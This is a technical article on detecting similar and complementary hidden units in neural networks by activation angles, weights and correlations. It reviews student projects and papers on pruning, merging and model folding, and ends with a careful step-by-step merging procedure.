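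Several student projects at the Australian National University applied the cutoffs to larger networks. Caelli tested them on a layer of 110 sigmoid units in a digit classifier. The angles ranged from about 40° to 150°, so the original cutoffs removed nothing. With cutoffs of 55° and 135°, between 51 and 64 units remained and accuracy fell from 98.35% to 97.9%. With 70° and 135°, 14 to 22 units remained and accuracy fell to 92.36%. But Caelli retrained the network after each removal, so we can't tell whether the removed units were redundant or the others learned to replace them. Xu found almost no pairs below 40° in a layer of 600 units. Ventigan, in *Deep Neural Network Reduction Based on Layer Activation Vector Angles*, found no pair that met either cutoff in the last hidden layer of a deep network, though that network had learned almost nothing. These projects suggest that the original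 cutoffs are strict, but they don't test whether the cutoffs identify the right pairs.

### What "low similarity" means

Two units are opposite only if their cosine similarity is near −1. A cosine near 0 can also be called "low similarity", but it usually means that the units are unrelated.

When each unit's activations are measured from their average, the cosine similarity between two units equals their correlation. Its square is the share of one unit's variance that a linear function of the other can predict. This share is 93% for a cosine of −0.966, 25% for −0.5, and 1% for −0.1. Two units with a cosine of −0.5 therefore tend to move in opposite directions, but a linear function of one cannot predict three quarters of the other's variance.

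Two units can be related even if their correlation is 0, because a correlation of 0 rules out only straight-line relations. For example, if z is distributed symmetrically around 0, z and |z| have a correlation of 0 even though z determines |z|.

Scoring units in pairs can also miss larger groups that cancel out. Suppose two units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a third unit's activation is always their sum. The third unit is 45° from each of the others, so no pair passes either cutoff. But if the write weights are 1, 1 and −1, the three units cancel completely. Xu reports that Gedeon and Harris included groups of more than two among the units that could be removed from a network, but Xu's own program checked for complementary units only in pairs.

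In *Determination of the number of redundant hidden units*, Tamura, Tateishi and colleagues (1993) instead put the whole layer's activations into one matrix and compute its rank. The rank is the size of the largest set of units in which no unit's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. In the example the rank is 2, so one of the three units is redundant. The rank shows how many units are redundant, but not which units oppose each other.

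### Activations that are never negative

If activations are never negative and aren't centred, the angle between two units' activation vectors can't exceed 90°. Ji's *Network Reduction Based on Hidden Neuron Distinctiveness* left ReLU activations uncentred and concluded that the network had no opposite units. The measure would have led to the same conclusion for any ReLU network.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, hardly helps cosine similarity detect opposed pairs. Xu argued that leaky ReLU activations need no centring because they can be negative, which allows angles up to 180°. But with the usual multiplier of 0.01 and a z that follows a bell curve centred on zero, units with inputs z and −z have a cosine similarity of −0.02, which is an angle of about 91°.

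Centring on the average is better, but it still gives perfectly opposed ReLU units a correlation of only about −0.47. To see why, let z follow the standard normal distribution, and let a = ReLU(z) and b = ReLU(−z). One of the two is always zero, so ab is always zero and the uncentred cosine is exactly 0. The correlation takes a few more steps:

- The average of a is the integral of z times the normal density over positive z, which is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The average of b is the same.
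- The average of a² is ½, because a² equals z² on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and z² averages 1 on both halves.
- The variance of each unit is therefore ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.
- The covariance is the average of ab minus the product of the two averages, or 0 − 1/(2π) ≈ −0.159.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

correlation = −1/(π − 1) ≈ −0.467,

which is an angle of about 118°. The read weights are exactly opposite, but the pair is far from the 165° cutoff.

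Rarely active units score even closer to zero. The covariance of two nonnegative activations can't be lower than minus the product of their averages. If a unit is active on a fraction p of the inputs, the square of its average is at most p/(1 − p) times its variance. So if both units are active on a fraction p, their correlation can't fall below −p/(1 − p):

| Share of inputs on which each unit is active | Lowest possible correlation |
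|---|---|
| 50% | −1 |
| 30% | −0.43 |
| 10% | −0.11 |
| 1% | −0.01 |

Two ReLU units with the same activity rate can pass the 165° test only if each is active on at least 49% of the inputs. Most latents in a sparse autoencoder are active too rarely to pass, however opposed they are.

Comparing the units before ReLU avoids this problem, because z and −z have a correlation of −1. But it ignores the biases, so the pair ReLU(z − 5) and ReLU(−z − 5) also scores −1, even though these units would almost never be active. We therefore also need to know how often each unit is active, and how often both are active together.

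### Weights or behaviour

In *Progressive image compression*, Gedeon and Harris (1992) used distinctiveness to shrink the hidden layer of an image-compression network in stages, until the image quality was as low as the user would accept. Gedeon later found that weights couldn't replace activations for this task. He saw this as a case of the functional equivalence problem, deciding when different weights compute the same function, and considered that problem computationally intractable. In *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, Kurková and Kainen (1994) had already characterized when two sets of weights give the same function in a network with one hidden layer.

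For two units in the same layer, the relation between weights and behaviour is simple up to the activation function. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the correlation between w₁·x and w₂·x is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

The correlation between two units' values before the activation function equals the cosine of their read weights if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated, which may explain Gedeon's result. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, units with read weights (1, 0) and (0, −1) have a read-weight cosine of 0, but their values before the activation function have a correlation of −0.9.

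In *An Improved Weight Matrix Indicator of Hidden Neuron Functionality*, Yiran Wang repeated Gedeon's comparison on a network with 25 sigmoid units, trained to recognize three kinds of music from listeners' brain activity. Wang repeatedly removed one unit from the pair with the most similar or most opposite activations, and recorded the smallest angle by each measure along the way. The activation angle mostly rose as the network shrank. When Wang scaled all the weights by the largest and smallest in the layer, as Gedeon had, the weight angle fell over the first 15 removals. It followed the activation angle more closely when Wang scaled each unit's weights separately.

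This is weak evidence for using weights. The network was right on 35% of new examples, which is about chance, and two measures can give similar smallest angles but choose different pairs. Scaling the weights is also risky because it moves the zero point and can change a weight's sign, which has a meaning that a sigmoid activation's distance from 0.5 lacks. For example, the read weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6, but scaling each to run from −0.5 to 0.5 makes them exact opposites. Wang also left out the biases and suggests including them in future.

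### Comparing all three together

Units with opposite effects can also have similar activations. The two exclusive-or units have a correlation of 0.82, which corresponds to an angle of 35°, so they would count as similar under Caelli's wider cutoffs. The units that form a gated linear unit would count as similar even under the 15° cutoff. No measure of activations alone can show that the write weights in these pairs have opposite signs.

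We can combine the activations and write weights in one formula. Let r be the correlation between the activations and c the cosine of the write weights. Let A be the first unit's standard deviation times the length of its write weights, and let B be the same for the second unit. The variance of their joint contribution, summed over all outputs, is A² + B² + 2rcAB. Dividing by the sum of the separate variances gives

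ratio = 1 + rc · 2AB/(A² + B²).

The ratio is 0 if the units cancel completely, 1 if their contributions are uncorrelated and 2 if they reinforce each other fully. It depends on the product rc, so reversing the signs of both the activation and the write weights of one unit leaves the ratio unchanged. The antipodality score for sparse autoencoders is also a product of two cosines, but it uses read weights instead of activations and doesn't account for the units' sizes.

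A low ratio identifies a cancelling pair but doesn't show whether the remainder matters. Three of the pairs discussed so far illustrate this:

| Pair | Ratio | Can one unit replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or units | 0.2 | No |
| Dog detectors with write weights of +10 and −9 | 0.006 | Yes |
| Softplus units forming a gated linear unit (ε = 0.01) | 0.0004 | No |

The last value assumes that the gate and the linear part have independent standard normal inputs. The redundant pair's ratio falls between those of the two useful pairs, so no cutoff on the ratio would separate it from both.

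A fuller comparison looks at the activations, read weights and write weights together:

1. Run a large and varied set of inputs through the network. Record each unit's value before and after the activation function, how often it is active, and how often each pair is active together.
2. For each pair, compute the correlations before and after the activation function, the cosine of the read weights with the biases alongside, and the cosine of the write weights. For gated neurons, use the sign-free product of cosines for the input and write weights and compare the gate weights separately.
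3. Compute the ratio, and keep the pairs whose scores are more extreme than those of a random baseline.
4. Use the combination of scores to form a hypothesis about each remaining pair.
5. If the ratio is near 0, look at the inputs on which the joint contribution is furthest from its average, and check whether the same kinds of input stand out in new data.

| Activations | Read weights | Write weights | Likely explanation |
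|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Alike | Alike | Duplicates |
| Alike | Alike | Opposite | A redundant cancelling pair, a threshold or interval, or a gated linear unit |
| Alike | Near a right angle | Opposite | Units that cancel only because their inputs vary together in these data |
| Opposite | Opposite | Alike | Tanh or sigmoid units that cancel |
| Opposite | Opposite | Opposite | Tanh or sigmoid units that reinforce each other |
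| Seldom active together | Opposite | Alike | ReLU units that compute an absolute value |
| Seldom active together | Opposite | Opposite | ReLU units that carry a signed quantity |
| Unrelated | Near a right angle | Opposite | Separate detectors that push the output in opposite directions |

The second row includes both redundant and useful pairs, and the fifth step is mainly for telling them apart. For the dog detectors, the remainder is a smaller copy of each unit's own response. For the exclusive-or units, it is highest when exactly one input is 1, a pattern that neither unit's activation shows. If the remainder depends on the input in a way that neither activation does, the pair probably computes something.

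The cosines also do not measure vector length, which matters for tanh units, so anyone who finds a match in the first row should compare the lengths and biases too.

### Which inputs to use

With few input patterns, many pairs of units will have strong negative correlations by chance. If two units are unrelated and their activations are normally distributed, their correlation over 16 patterns will be −0.5 or lower about one time in 40. A layer of 110 units has 5,995 pairs, so we would expect about 145 of them to reach that level by chance alone.

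Ji's project is an extreme case. The task was to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart, and Ji treated each digit as one pattern, so every unit's vector had only two numbers. Since neither number could be negative, all the vectors lay within a single 90° range, where at most 19 can be at least 5° apart. A 5° cutoff would therefore have marked at least 31 of the 50 units as unnecessary, however the network had been trained. Ji removed 40, and accuracy fell only from 99.60% to 99.45%, so the task needed few units, but the small angles aren't evidence that the removed units were duplicates.

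The inputs should also cover situations where the units might differ. Xu found that training and test images led to almost the same removals, but both sets came from the same collection. Two neurons in a language model might have identical activations on news articles but respond differently to computer code. Someone who tested them only on news would call them duplicates.

Measuring correlations for rarely active units takes much more data. Gurnee and colleagues computed correlations over 100 million tokens, while *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which follows similar neurons through training, uses 5 million. A neuron active on one token in 100,000 would be active about 1,000 times in the larger sample and 50 times in the smaller. Those 50 tokens might come from a few documents, and a single document could determine the correlation.

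### Chance matches and baselines

A layer with thousands of units has millions of pairs, so the highest and lowest scores will be extreme even if no units are related. We therefore need to know what scores chance would produce.

For weights there is an exact answer. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Richard Zhe Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses this to find connections between neurons in different layers, by comparing each neuron's write weights with the read weights of every neuron in later layers. In the smallest GPT-2 model, where d is 768 and the standard deviation is 0.036, there are about 623 million such pairs:

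| Cosine above this size, with either sign | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.50 | practically none | 2,066 |

A cosine of 0.2 is negligible by the standards of distinctiveness, but here it is strong evidence that training produced the match. The map records only the size of each cosine, so it doesn't distinguish neurons that excite a later neuron from those that inhibit it, and a search for opposed pairs has to keep the sign. The same law applies to the write weights of two neurons in the same layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or about 57 million same-layer pairs, and fewer than one of these should have a cosine below −0.2 by chance.

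For some components, many pairs easily beat a random baseline. When Richard Wang scored pairs of attention heads, about 47% were significantly above chance. He therefore compared each pair with others whose heads were the same number of layers apart, using the median and spread of their scores. He converted each score into a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the pair were typical for that distance. To limit false matches, he used the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of the m pairs from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m. This aims to keep the expected share of false matches among the accepted pairs to 5%. The procedure selected 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections.

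Activations have no such simple law, so researchers build a baseline from the network itself. Gurnee and colleagues replaced each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them by multiplying the layer's activations by a random matrix. For each neuron, they then took its highest correlation with any real neuron in another model and subtracted its highest correlation with any mixture. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also looks for neurons with similar responses across models, and filters the similarities to keep reliable pairs.

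To find opposites, we would look for the lowest correlation instead of the highest, but the random mixtures are then a poor baseline. They can be positive or negative, so their correlations can be more strongly negative than those of rarely active ReLU units can be, and real opposites could look weaker than chance. Shuffling each unit's activations across inputs gives a better baseline, because it breaks the relation between units but keeps how often and how strongly each one is active. In language models we should shuffle whole documents instead of single tokens, since neighbouring tokens are related.

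### The cost of comparing every pair

Computing the cosines is manageable, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. Richard Wang scales every weight vector to length 1, after which a single matrix multiplication gives all the cosines between two layers. For GPT-2 small, each multiplication produces a block of about 9.4 million cosines, taking up 38 megabytes. The program counts the scores in the block, saves the pairs above a cutoff and discards the rest before starting the next of the 66 blocks. The complete map, which also covers attention heads, took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small. For Pythia-6.9B, which has about 130 billion pairs of neurons, it took 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

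The same approach works within a layer, with one block for the read weights and another for the write weights. Each layer of a language model normalizes the residual stream before reading it, so Wang first builds the fixed part of that normalization into the read weights. Otherwise, the cosines would compare the stored weights, which differ from the directions the neurons read.

Correlating the activations of 3,072 neurons over 100 million tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ multiplications per layer, roughly 130,000 times as many as comparing their write weights. Memory needn't be a problem, because a program can update the averages and products as it goes instead of storing the activations. Correlating the neurons' values before the activation function takes about a sixteenth of the work, because a program can compute the covariance matrix of the 768 inputs once and apply the formula above.

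Summarising each unit's behaviour is another way to save work. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) samples the region of inputs where each neuron is active, hashes the result into a compact signature, then finds the best one-to-one matching between the neurons of two layers. This suits comparing two networks, but one-to-one matching would miss groups such as three units with write weights in the proportions 1, −2 and 1.

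A practical search can therefore screen all pairs by their weights and their correlations before the activation function, then measure the activations of the pairs that remain. Wang's results give some support for this order. On ordinary text, neurons whose write and read weights had an absolute cosine above 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The weights are a useful guide to which neurons act together, but the correlation is low enough that the activations still need to be checked.

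## Removing units without changing what the network computes

Gedeon and Harris deleted both units in a complementary pair because the two were supposed to cancel. *Distinctiveness Reduction Technique using Different Threshold Angles on Convolutional Neural Network*, a student paper by Zhou, argues that if one unit computes f and the other computes −f, then f + (−f) = 0, so removing both doesn't change what the network computes. For sigmoid units, this sum leaves out the outgoing weights and a constant.

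### Testing the deletion rule

Suppose that h₂ = 1 − h₁ on every input, so the two sigmoid units are perfectly complementary. Together they contribute

v₁h₁ + v₂(1 − h₁) = (v₁ − v₂)h₁ + v₂.

Deleting both units preserves the network's output only if v₁ = v₂ and we add v₂ to the output bias. If v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 1, the pair contributes 2h₁ + 1, which varies with the input. The table compares three ways of removing units from this pair.

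| h₁ | h₂ | Original pair | Delete both | Delete both, add 2 to the bias | Delete unit 2, set v₁ to 2, add 1 to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |

Only the last method leaves the network's function unchanged, and it reduces the number of units by one instead of two. In a network with several outputs, deleting both units requires v₁ and v₂ to match on every output.

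Weight decay makes it unlikely that complementary sigmoid units will have equal write weights. For example, changing the write weights from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1 and raising the output bias by 2 leaves the function unchanged, but reduces the sum of the squared write weights from 10 to 2. Weight decay therefore tends to give the units opposite write weights, and deleting both units does the most damage in that case.

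In another student paper, *Network Reduction for Fully-connected Layer and Convolution Layer*, Zhao used tanh units and changed the rule to keep one unit of each complementary pair and subtract the removed unit's write weight from the kept unit's. If h₂ = −h₁, this leaves the network's output exactly the same, with no constant left over.

Merging similar units by adding the wrong weights also changes what the network computes. In a third student paper, *Neural Network Pruning Using Distinctiveness Measurement*, Qian merged two similar sigmoid units by adding their read weights and biases. If two identical units each receive a total of 1, their activations add up to 2 × sigmoid(1) ≈ 1.46, but the merged unit produces sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.88. Qian blamed the curve of the sigmoid function and retrained the network. For identical units, adding the write weights instead would have preserved the sum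 exactly, with no retraining.

### A merge for any correlated pair

These exact cases are all examples of one procedure. To remove unit j and let unit i make up for it, we record both activations on a set of inputs and fit a straight line,

h_j ≈ α + βh_i.

Then we add βv_j to v_i, add αv_j to the output bias, and delete unit j. For duplicates, α is 0 and β is 1. For complementary sigmoid units, α is 1 and β is −1, which gives the last column of the table above. For opposite tanh units, α is 0 and β is −1.

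If the fit isn't perfect, the output changes by v_j times whatever the line fails to predict. Let s_j be the standard deviation of h_j and ρ the correlation between the two activations. The error then has a standard deviation of

|v_j|·s_j·√(1 − ρ²).

When we measure activations from their averages, ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, so √(1 − ρ²) is the sine of that angle. At Gedeon and Harris's cutoff of 165°, the sine is 0.26, so a merge leaves 26% of |v_j|·s_j, the error from replacing unit j with its average. The fit is equally good in both directions, so the error is smaller if we remove the unit with the smaller |v|·s.

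Zhao's version adds or subtracts the whole write weight without fitting β. For units with equal standard deviations, its error is 2·sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the units if they are similar and 180° minus that angle if they are complementary.

| θ | Error with fitted β | Error with the whole write weight |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 26% | 26% |
| 30° | 50% | 52% |
| 45° | 71% | 77% |
| 60° | 87% | 100% |
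| 75° | 97% | 122% |

The two methods give nearly the same results up to 30°. At 60°, the whole-weight merge is no better than deleting the unit and keeping its average, and beyond 60° it is worse.

The simplest special case sets β to zero. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) deletes the units whose activations vary least and adds their average contribution to the next layer's bias. *Elimination-compensation pruning for fully-connected neural networks* (Ballini, Muscarnera and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to single weights. It adjusts the neighbouring bias to compensate for each removed weight and ranks the weights by how much the output would still change after the best adjustment.

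At the other extreme, all the remaining units can share the work. *CORP* (2026) fits the removed activations h_P from all the kept activations h_S,

h_P ≈ Bh_S + c,

and then changes the write weights from W_S to W_S + W_P·B and the bias from b to b + W_P·c. This handles groups that a search by pairs would miss. In the earlier example of a unit whose activation is always the sum of two others, the fit finds coefficients of 1 and 1 and removes that unit exactly.

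Compensating for removed units can change our estimate of how redundant a network is. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) pruned student networks that had learned to imitate a teacher network, with and without refitting the output layer after each removal. Wider students needed more neurons after pruning without refitting, but the number no longer grew with width when the output layer was refitted. Many of the neurons that wider students had seemed to need were therefore redundant, but removing them required refitting the output layer.

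### A near-perfect match that fails

The error formula contains the write weight, which a similarity score ignores. This matters most for the pairs in channels to infinity, which compute a gated linear unit. Their activations differ by about 2ε(Δ·x)σ′(w·x), and the unit we remove has a write weight of about −a/(2ε). Multiplying the two gives an error of about

a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x),

which is the whole gated term. The distance ε has dropped out. As the two units become more alike, their write weights grow just fast enough to keep the damage the same.

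With ε = 0.01 and w·x and Δ·x as independent standard normal variables, the angle between the activations of the earlier softplus pair is only 1.2°. If the write weights are 50.5 and −49.5, merging the pair leaves one unit with a write weight of about 1.01. For w·x = 1, the original pair contributes 2.775 when Δ·x is 2 and −0.149 when Δ·x is −2. The merged unit contributes 1.33 and 1.30, so merging removes almost all of the response to Δ·x.

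We can catch this by comparing the merging error with the standard deviation of the pair's joint contribution, instead of with one unit's activation. The table shows this comparison for four pairs. From each pair, we remove the unit that causes the smaller error. In the third row, half the photographs show no dog, 40% show adult dogs and 10% show puppies. Unit B's activation for puppies is 0.9 instead of 1.

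| Pair | Angle between activations | Merging error as a share of the joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or units | 35° | 82% |
| Softplus units forming a gated linear unit | 1.2° | 71% |
| Dog detectors (+10 and −9) that differ on puppies | 3.3° | 40% |
| Dog detectors (+10 and −9) that never differ | 0° | 0% |

This measure separates the redundant pair in the last row from the other three, although all four have fairly similar activations. The exclusive-or pair has the largest error. If we merge h₂ into h₁, the fitted β is 0.5 and the new write weight is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the output is 0.5 for every input. Merging h₁ into h₂ instead gives outputs of 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0, but the correct outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

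A small merging error shows that a merge is safe, but a large one doesn't prove that the network needs both units. Merging the two ReLU units that carry a signed quantity z leaves an error of 52% if z is standard normal, although one unit with a large enough bias can carry z if z has known limits. The merge fails because it keeps the remaining unit's read weights and bias fixed.

### Pruning by angle

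The three student papers report how applying these rules to real networks affected accuracy. Qian trained networks with 36 sigmoid units to sort small image regions into seven classes, using 210 training examples and 2,100 test examples. The program deleted both units of each complementary pair without correcting the bias, merged similar units, and then retrained the network for 500 epochs. It repeated this cycle up to ten times. The table gives the best result at each of several cutoffs.

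| Cutoff for similar units | Units left | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 22 | 90.7% |
| 30° | 13 | 90.3% |
| 37° | 11 | 91.3% |
| 40° | 8 | 87.4% |
| 45° | 5 | 84.0% |
| 50° | 5 | 65.0% |
| 60° | 2 | 49.4% |

The unpruned networks scored about 90%, so roughly two thirds of the units were dispensable for this task once the remaining units had been retrained. Accuracy dropped sharply right after the first pruning, and retraining restored it. As with Caelli's networks, the final figures are therefore weak evidence about whether the deleted units were redundant. Qian also trained networks of 13 units from scratch. The best of these reached 83.7%, while the best pruned network of that size in the same comparison reached 89.2%. Extra units may help a network find a good solution during training even if they can be removed afterwards.

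Zhao's experiment is more informative about redundancy because Zhao didn't retrain the networks. They had one layer of 50 to 200 tanh units and classified handwritten digits with 92% to 96% accuracy. With cutoffs up to about 40°, accuracy barely changed, but few units disappeared. Between 40° and 60°, the number of removed units grew quickly and accuracy fell slowly. Beyond about 60°, accuracy fell fast, perhaps because a whole-weight merge is mathematically no better than deletion from that angle on.

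In ten runs, Zhou pruned a layer of 50 sigmoid units in a digit classifier that was about 98% accurate. Cutoffs of 15° to 22.5° removed about five units or fewer and left accuracy almost unchanged. A 30° cutoff removed about ten units and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points. A 45° cutoff removed about 30 units, and accuracy ranged from around 96% to less than 80% between runs.

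All three papers report totals that combine similar and complementary pairs, and none isolates the effect of deleting both complements. How well the rule works in practice is therefore still unknown, and the algebra is better evidence for it than these totals.

### Duplicate filters in image networks

Larger experiments have mostly looked for duplicates, which are the safest units to merge. In *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with first layers of 100, 500 and 1,000 units. They linked any two units whose incoming weights had a cosine similarity above 0.9 and counted the connected groups.

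| Units in the first layer | Groups | Units beyond one per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 500 | 277 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 356 | 64% |

Making the layer ten times wider produced only about four times as many distinct groups. Dropout slightly reduced the number of duplicates in most of the settings tested, whereas Xu, Zhang and Zhou found that dropout promotes condensation. In convolutional networks, near-duplicates were uncommon in the first layer and absent from later ones.

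To merge a group, RoyChowdhury and colleagues scaled each unit's read weights to length 1, adjusted its write weights to compensate, and replaced the group with one unit that had the average of the read weights and the sum of the write weights. In the fully connected networks, merging preserved accuracy better than deleting the units with the smallest weights. In the convolutional networks, deleting small filters worked as well or better, because looser similarity cutoffs led to merging filters that were actually different.

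Like any method that links pairs into chains, this grouping can merge units that aren't very similar. Two units with a cosine of 0.9 are 26° apart, so if A is linked to B and B to C, A and C can be 52° apart, with a cosine of only 0.62, and still be merged. The search also ignored negative cosines, so it doesn't show how many filters had opposites.

Srinivas and Babu (2015) had already pruned networks without training data in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure removes near-duplicates one pair at a time, which avoids the chains.

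### Newer methods that make up for what they remove

Researchers now call the merging of whole clusters "model folding". In *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) group units with similar weights using k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of k averages, and replace each group with one unit. The method needs neither training data nor retraining. They tested it on networks as large as the language model LLaMA-7B.

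Folding has to correct for a loss of variance. If two units have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, their average has (1 + ρ)/2 times the variance of either one. Averaging preserves all of the variance for duplicates, 75% at a correlation of 0.5, and none for complementary units, whose average is constant. Folding a complementary pair by simple averaging would erase its signal. Grouping units by their weights normally keeps such pairs from being folded together, because opposite read weights are far apart.

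In *Cut Less, Fold More*, Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared folding with pruning on more than 1,000 trained networks. They also proved that folding reconstructs the weights more accurately, provided the folded layer may have one more unit than the pruned layer. One extra unit is enough because folding can keep every unit that pruning keeps and replace all the others with one unit at their average. That average is at least as close to them as zero, which is what pruning puts in their place. In the experiments, folding usually gave higher accuracy, especially at moderate to high compression, although the advantage shrank or reversed under some training settings.

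Small errors in the weights don't guarantee small errors in the output. The theorem's extension to outputs assumes the network's function is smooth. A channel pair makes that assumption doubtful, because changing its read weights by 0.01 removes a whole computation.

*GRAIL* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to repair some of the damage from pruning or folding. It runs a small set of unlabelled inputs through the original network, fits a linear map from the smaller layer's activations to the original ones, and merges that map into the next layer's weights. This is a version of the linear fit described above, applied to all the units in a layer at once.

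In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) treated choosing which units to merge and choosing what to replace them with as separate steps. They trained ten networks with layers of 1,024 sigmoid units on MNIST and ten more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. To group units, they compared either their read weights, biases and write weights or their activations on 10,000 inputs. To replace each group, they either averaged the weights or fitted new read weights to the activations. For the fit, they averaged the group's activations, applied the inverse sigmoid, ln(h/(1 − h)), to find the total input that would produce that average, and used linear regression to find read weights that give this total.

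At strong compression, grouping units by their weights and replacing them based on their activations worked best, far better than ordinary pruning. Even random noise worked as input for the replacement step, but it did poorly for grouping.

Kuniya and Ohkubo think grouping units by weights works better because activations on a limited set of inputs carry only part of the information. Cancelling pairs may be another reason. The replacement unit's activation is an average of the group's activations, weighted by the size of each unit's write weight but not its sign. If A and B, with write weights of 10 and −9, are grouped together, the replacement unit gets a write weight of 1 and contributes about 0.95 for a puppy instead of 1.9. Grouping by activations would put A and B together, but grouping by weights tends to separate them because it includes their write weights. Nobody has tested whether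 this explains the difference.

In *Neural Differentiation in Deep Networks*, Wang and Jiang delete the least distinctive units. They score each unit by multiplying four measures: how diverse its activations are compared with those of other units, how varied its activations are, how sharply the loss curves when its weights change, and how large its weights are. On ImageNet, a MobileNet-V2 network pruned to 50% sparsity reached 71.25% accuracy, compared with 69.80% for the best competing method. At 90% sparsity, the figures were 56.39% and 42.46%.

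The diversity score, calculated in full, gives every unit in a layer the same redundancy, apart from a small constant added for numerical stability. The calculation breaks the units' correlation matrix into shared patterns, called eigenvectors. A unit's redundancy is the sum, over all patterns, of its squared weight in the pattern times the pattern's strength. That sum equals the unit's correlation with itself, which is always 1. The score can tell units apart only if the calculation drops the weaker patterns, as the approximate method that Wang and Jiang use for speed may do. Even then, squaring the weights removes their sign, so the score can't distinguish a duplicate from an opposite. Wang and Jiang also fine-tune (further train) their networks after pruning, so their accuracy figures have the same limitation as Qian's.

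### Exact compression

For one kind of network, we know exactly which units are unnecessary. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, gives a procedure that reduces a tanh network with one hidden layer to the smallest number of units that compute the same function on every possible input. It has three stages:

1. Remove each unit whose read weights are all zero, and add its constant contribution to the output bias.
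2. Merge all units whose read weights and biases are equal or exactly opposite, adding or subtracting their write weights.
3. Remove each merged unit whose write weight is now zero.

Consider a network with one input and five units:

y = 3·tanh(2x + 1) + tanh(−2x − 1) − 2·tanh(2x + 1) + 5·tanh(0.5) + 4·tanh(x).

The fourth unit doesn't depend on x, so the first stage moves its contribution, 2.31, into the bias. The second stage merges the first three units into one with a write weight of 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, and the third stage removes that unit. This leaves 4·tanh(x) + 2.31. No two of the three merged units cancel exactly, so a program that deleted only exactly cancelling pairs would have kept all three.

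Farrugia-Roberts calls the final number of units the rank of the network. Computing it is fast because sorting the units by their read weights and biases puts matching units next to each other. The proof that no smaller network computes the same function relies on Sussmann's 1992 theorem that units can be removed from a tanh network without changing its function only in these ways. Zero, constant and proportional units are redundant in any architecture, but other activation functions and deeper networks allow further kinds of redundancy that nobody has fully catalogued.

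### Why near-compression is hard

Trained networks rarely contain exact matches, so Farrugia-Roberts also asks how small a network could become if we first changed each weight by at most ε. The smallest rank within that distance is the proximate rank. A simple procedure for finding an upper limit on the proximate rank goes through the units in order and adds each to the first group whose founding member is within ε, or starts a new group if there is none.

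The result can depend on the order in which the procedure considers the units. Suppose three units have the same bias and read weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and ε is 0.1. Starting from 1.0, the procedure groups the first two units and leaves out the third. Starting from 1.1, it puts all three in one group.

Finding the best grouping is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If the network has one input, each unit is a point whose coordinates are its read weight and bias, and the problem is to decide whether r squares of a given size can cover all the points. Farrugia-Roberts proves that this is hard by arranging points along the lines of a logical circuit, so that a small cover exists only if some combination of true and false values satisfies the circuit.

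Units that lie close together can often be grouped in several ways. In some groupings, the write weights of a group sum to nearly zero, so the whole group cancels and can be removed. A second proof shows that finding these groupings is as hard as the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

These results concern the worst case. Farrugia-Roberts compares the problem to k-means clustering, which is also NP-complete but which a simple method often handles well in practice. An upper limit on the proximate rank can also show that a network is close to a smaller one. A high proximate rank doesn't rule out a smaller network that computes a similar function, because two networks can compute similar functions with very different weights.

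Whether weights count as close also depends on the chosen radius. At a radius of 0.01, the softplus pair with ε = 0.01 counts as mergeable, even though merging it removes the gated term. A similar test on trained networks should therefore use a radius that accounts for the size of the write weights, or check the output directly.

### A safe order of work

The failures above suggest working slowly and comparing outputs at each step:

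1. Set aside three groups of inputs. Use one to fit α and β, one to test the result, and one made up of rare or unusual cases.
2. Choose one pair and calculate its merging error as a share of its joint contribution.
3. Merge the pair and compare the network's outputs before and after on the second and third groups. Look at the largest changes as well as the average.
4. Undo the merge if any change is too large.
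5. Recalculate the remaining scores, since the merge has changed a write weight and may have created or destroyed a cancellation.
6. Save the merged network. Retrain a copy if better accuracy is needed, and report both.

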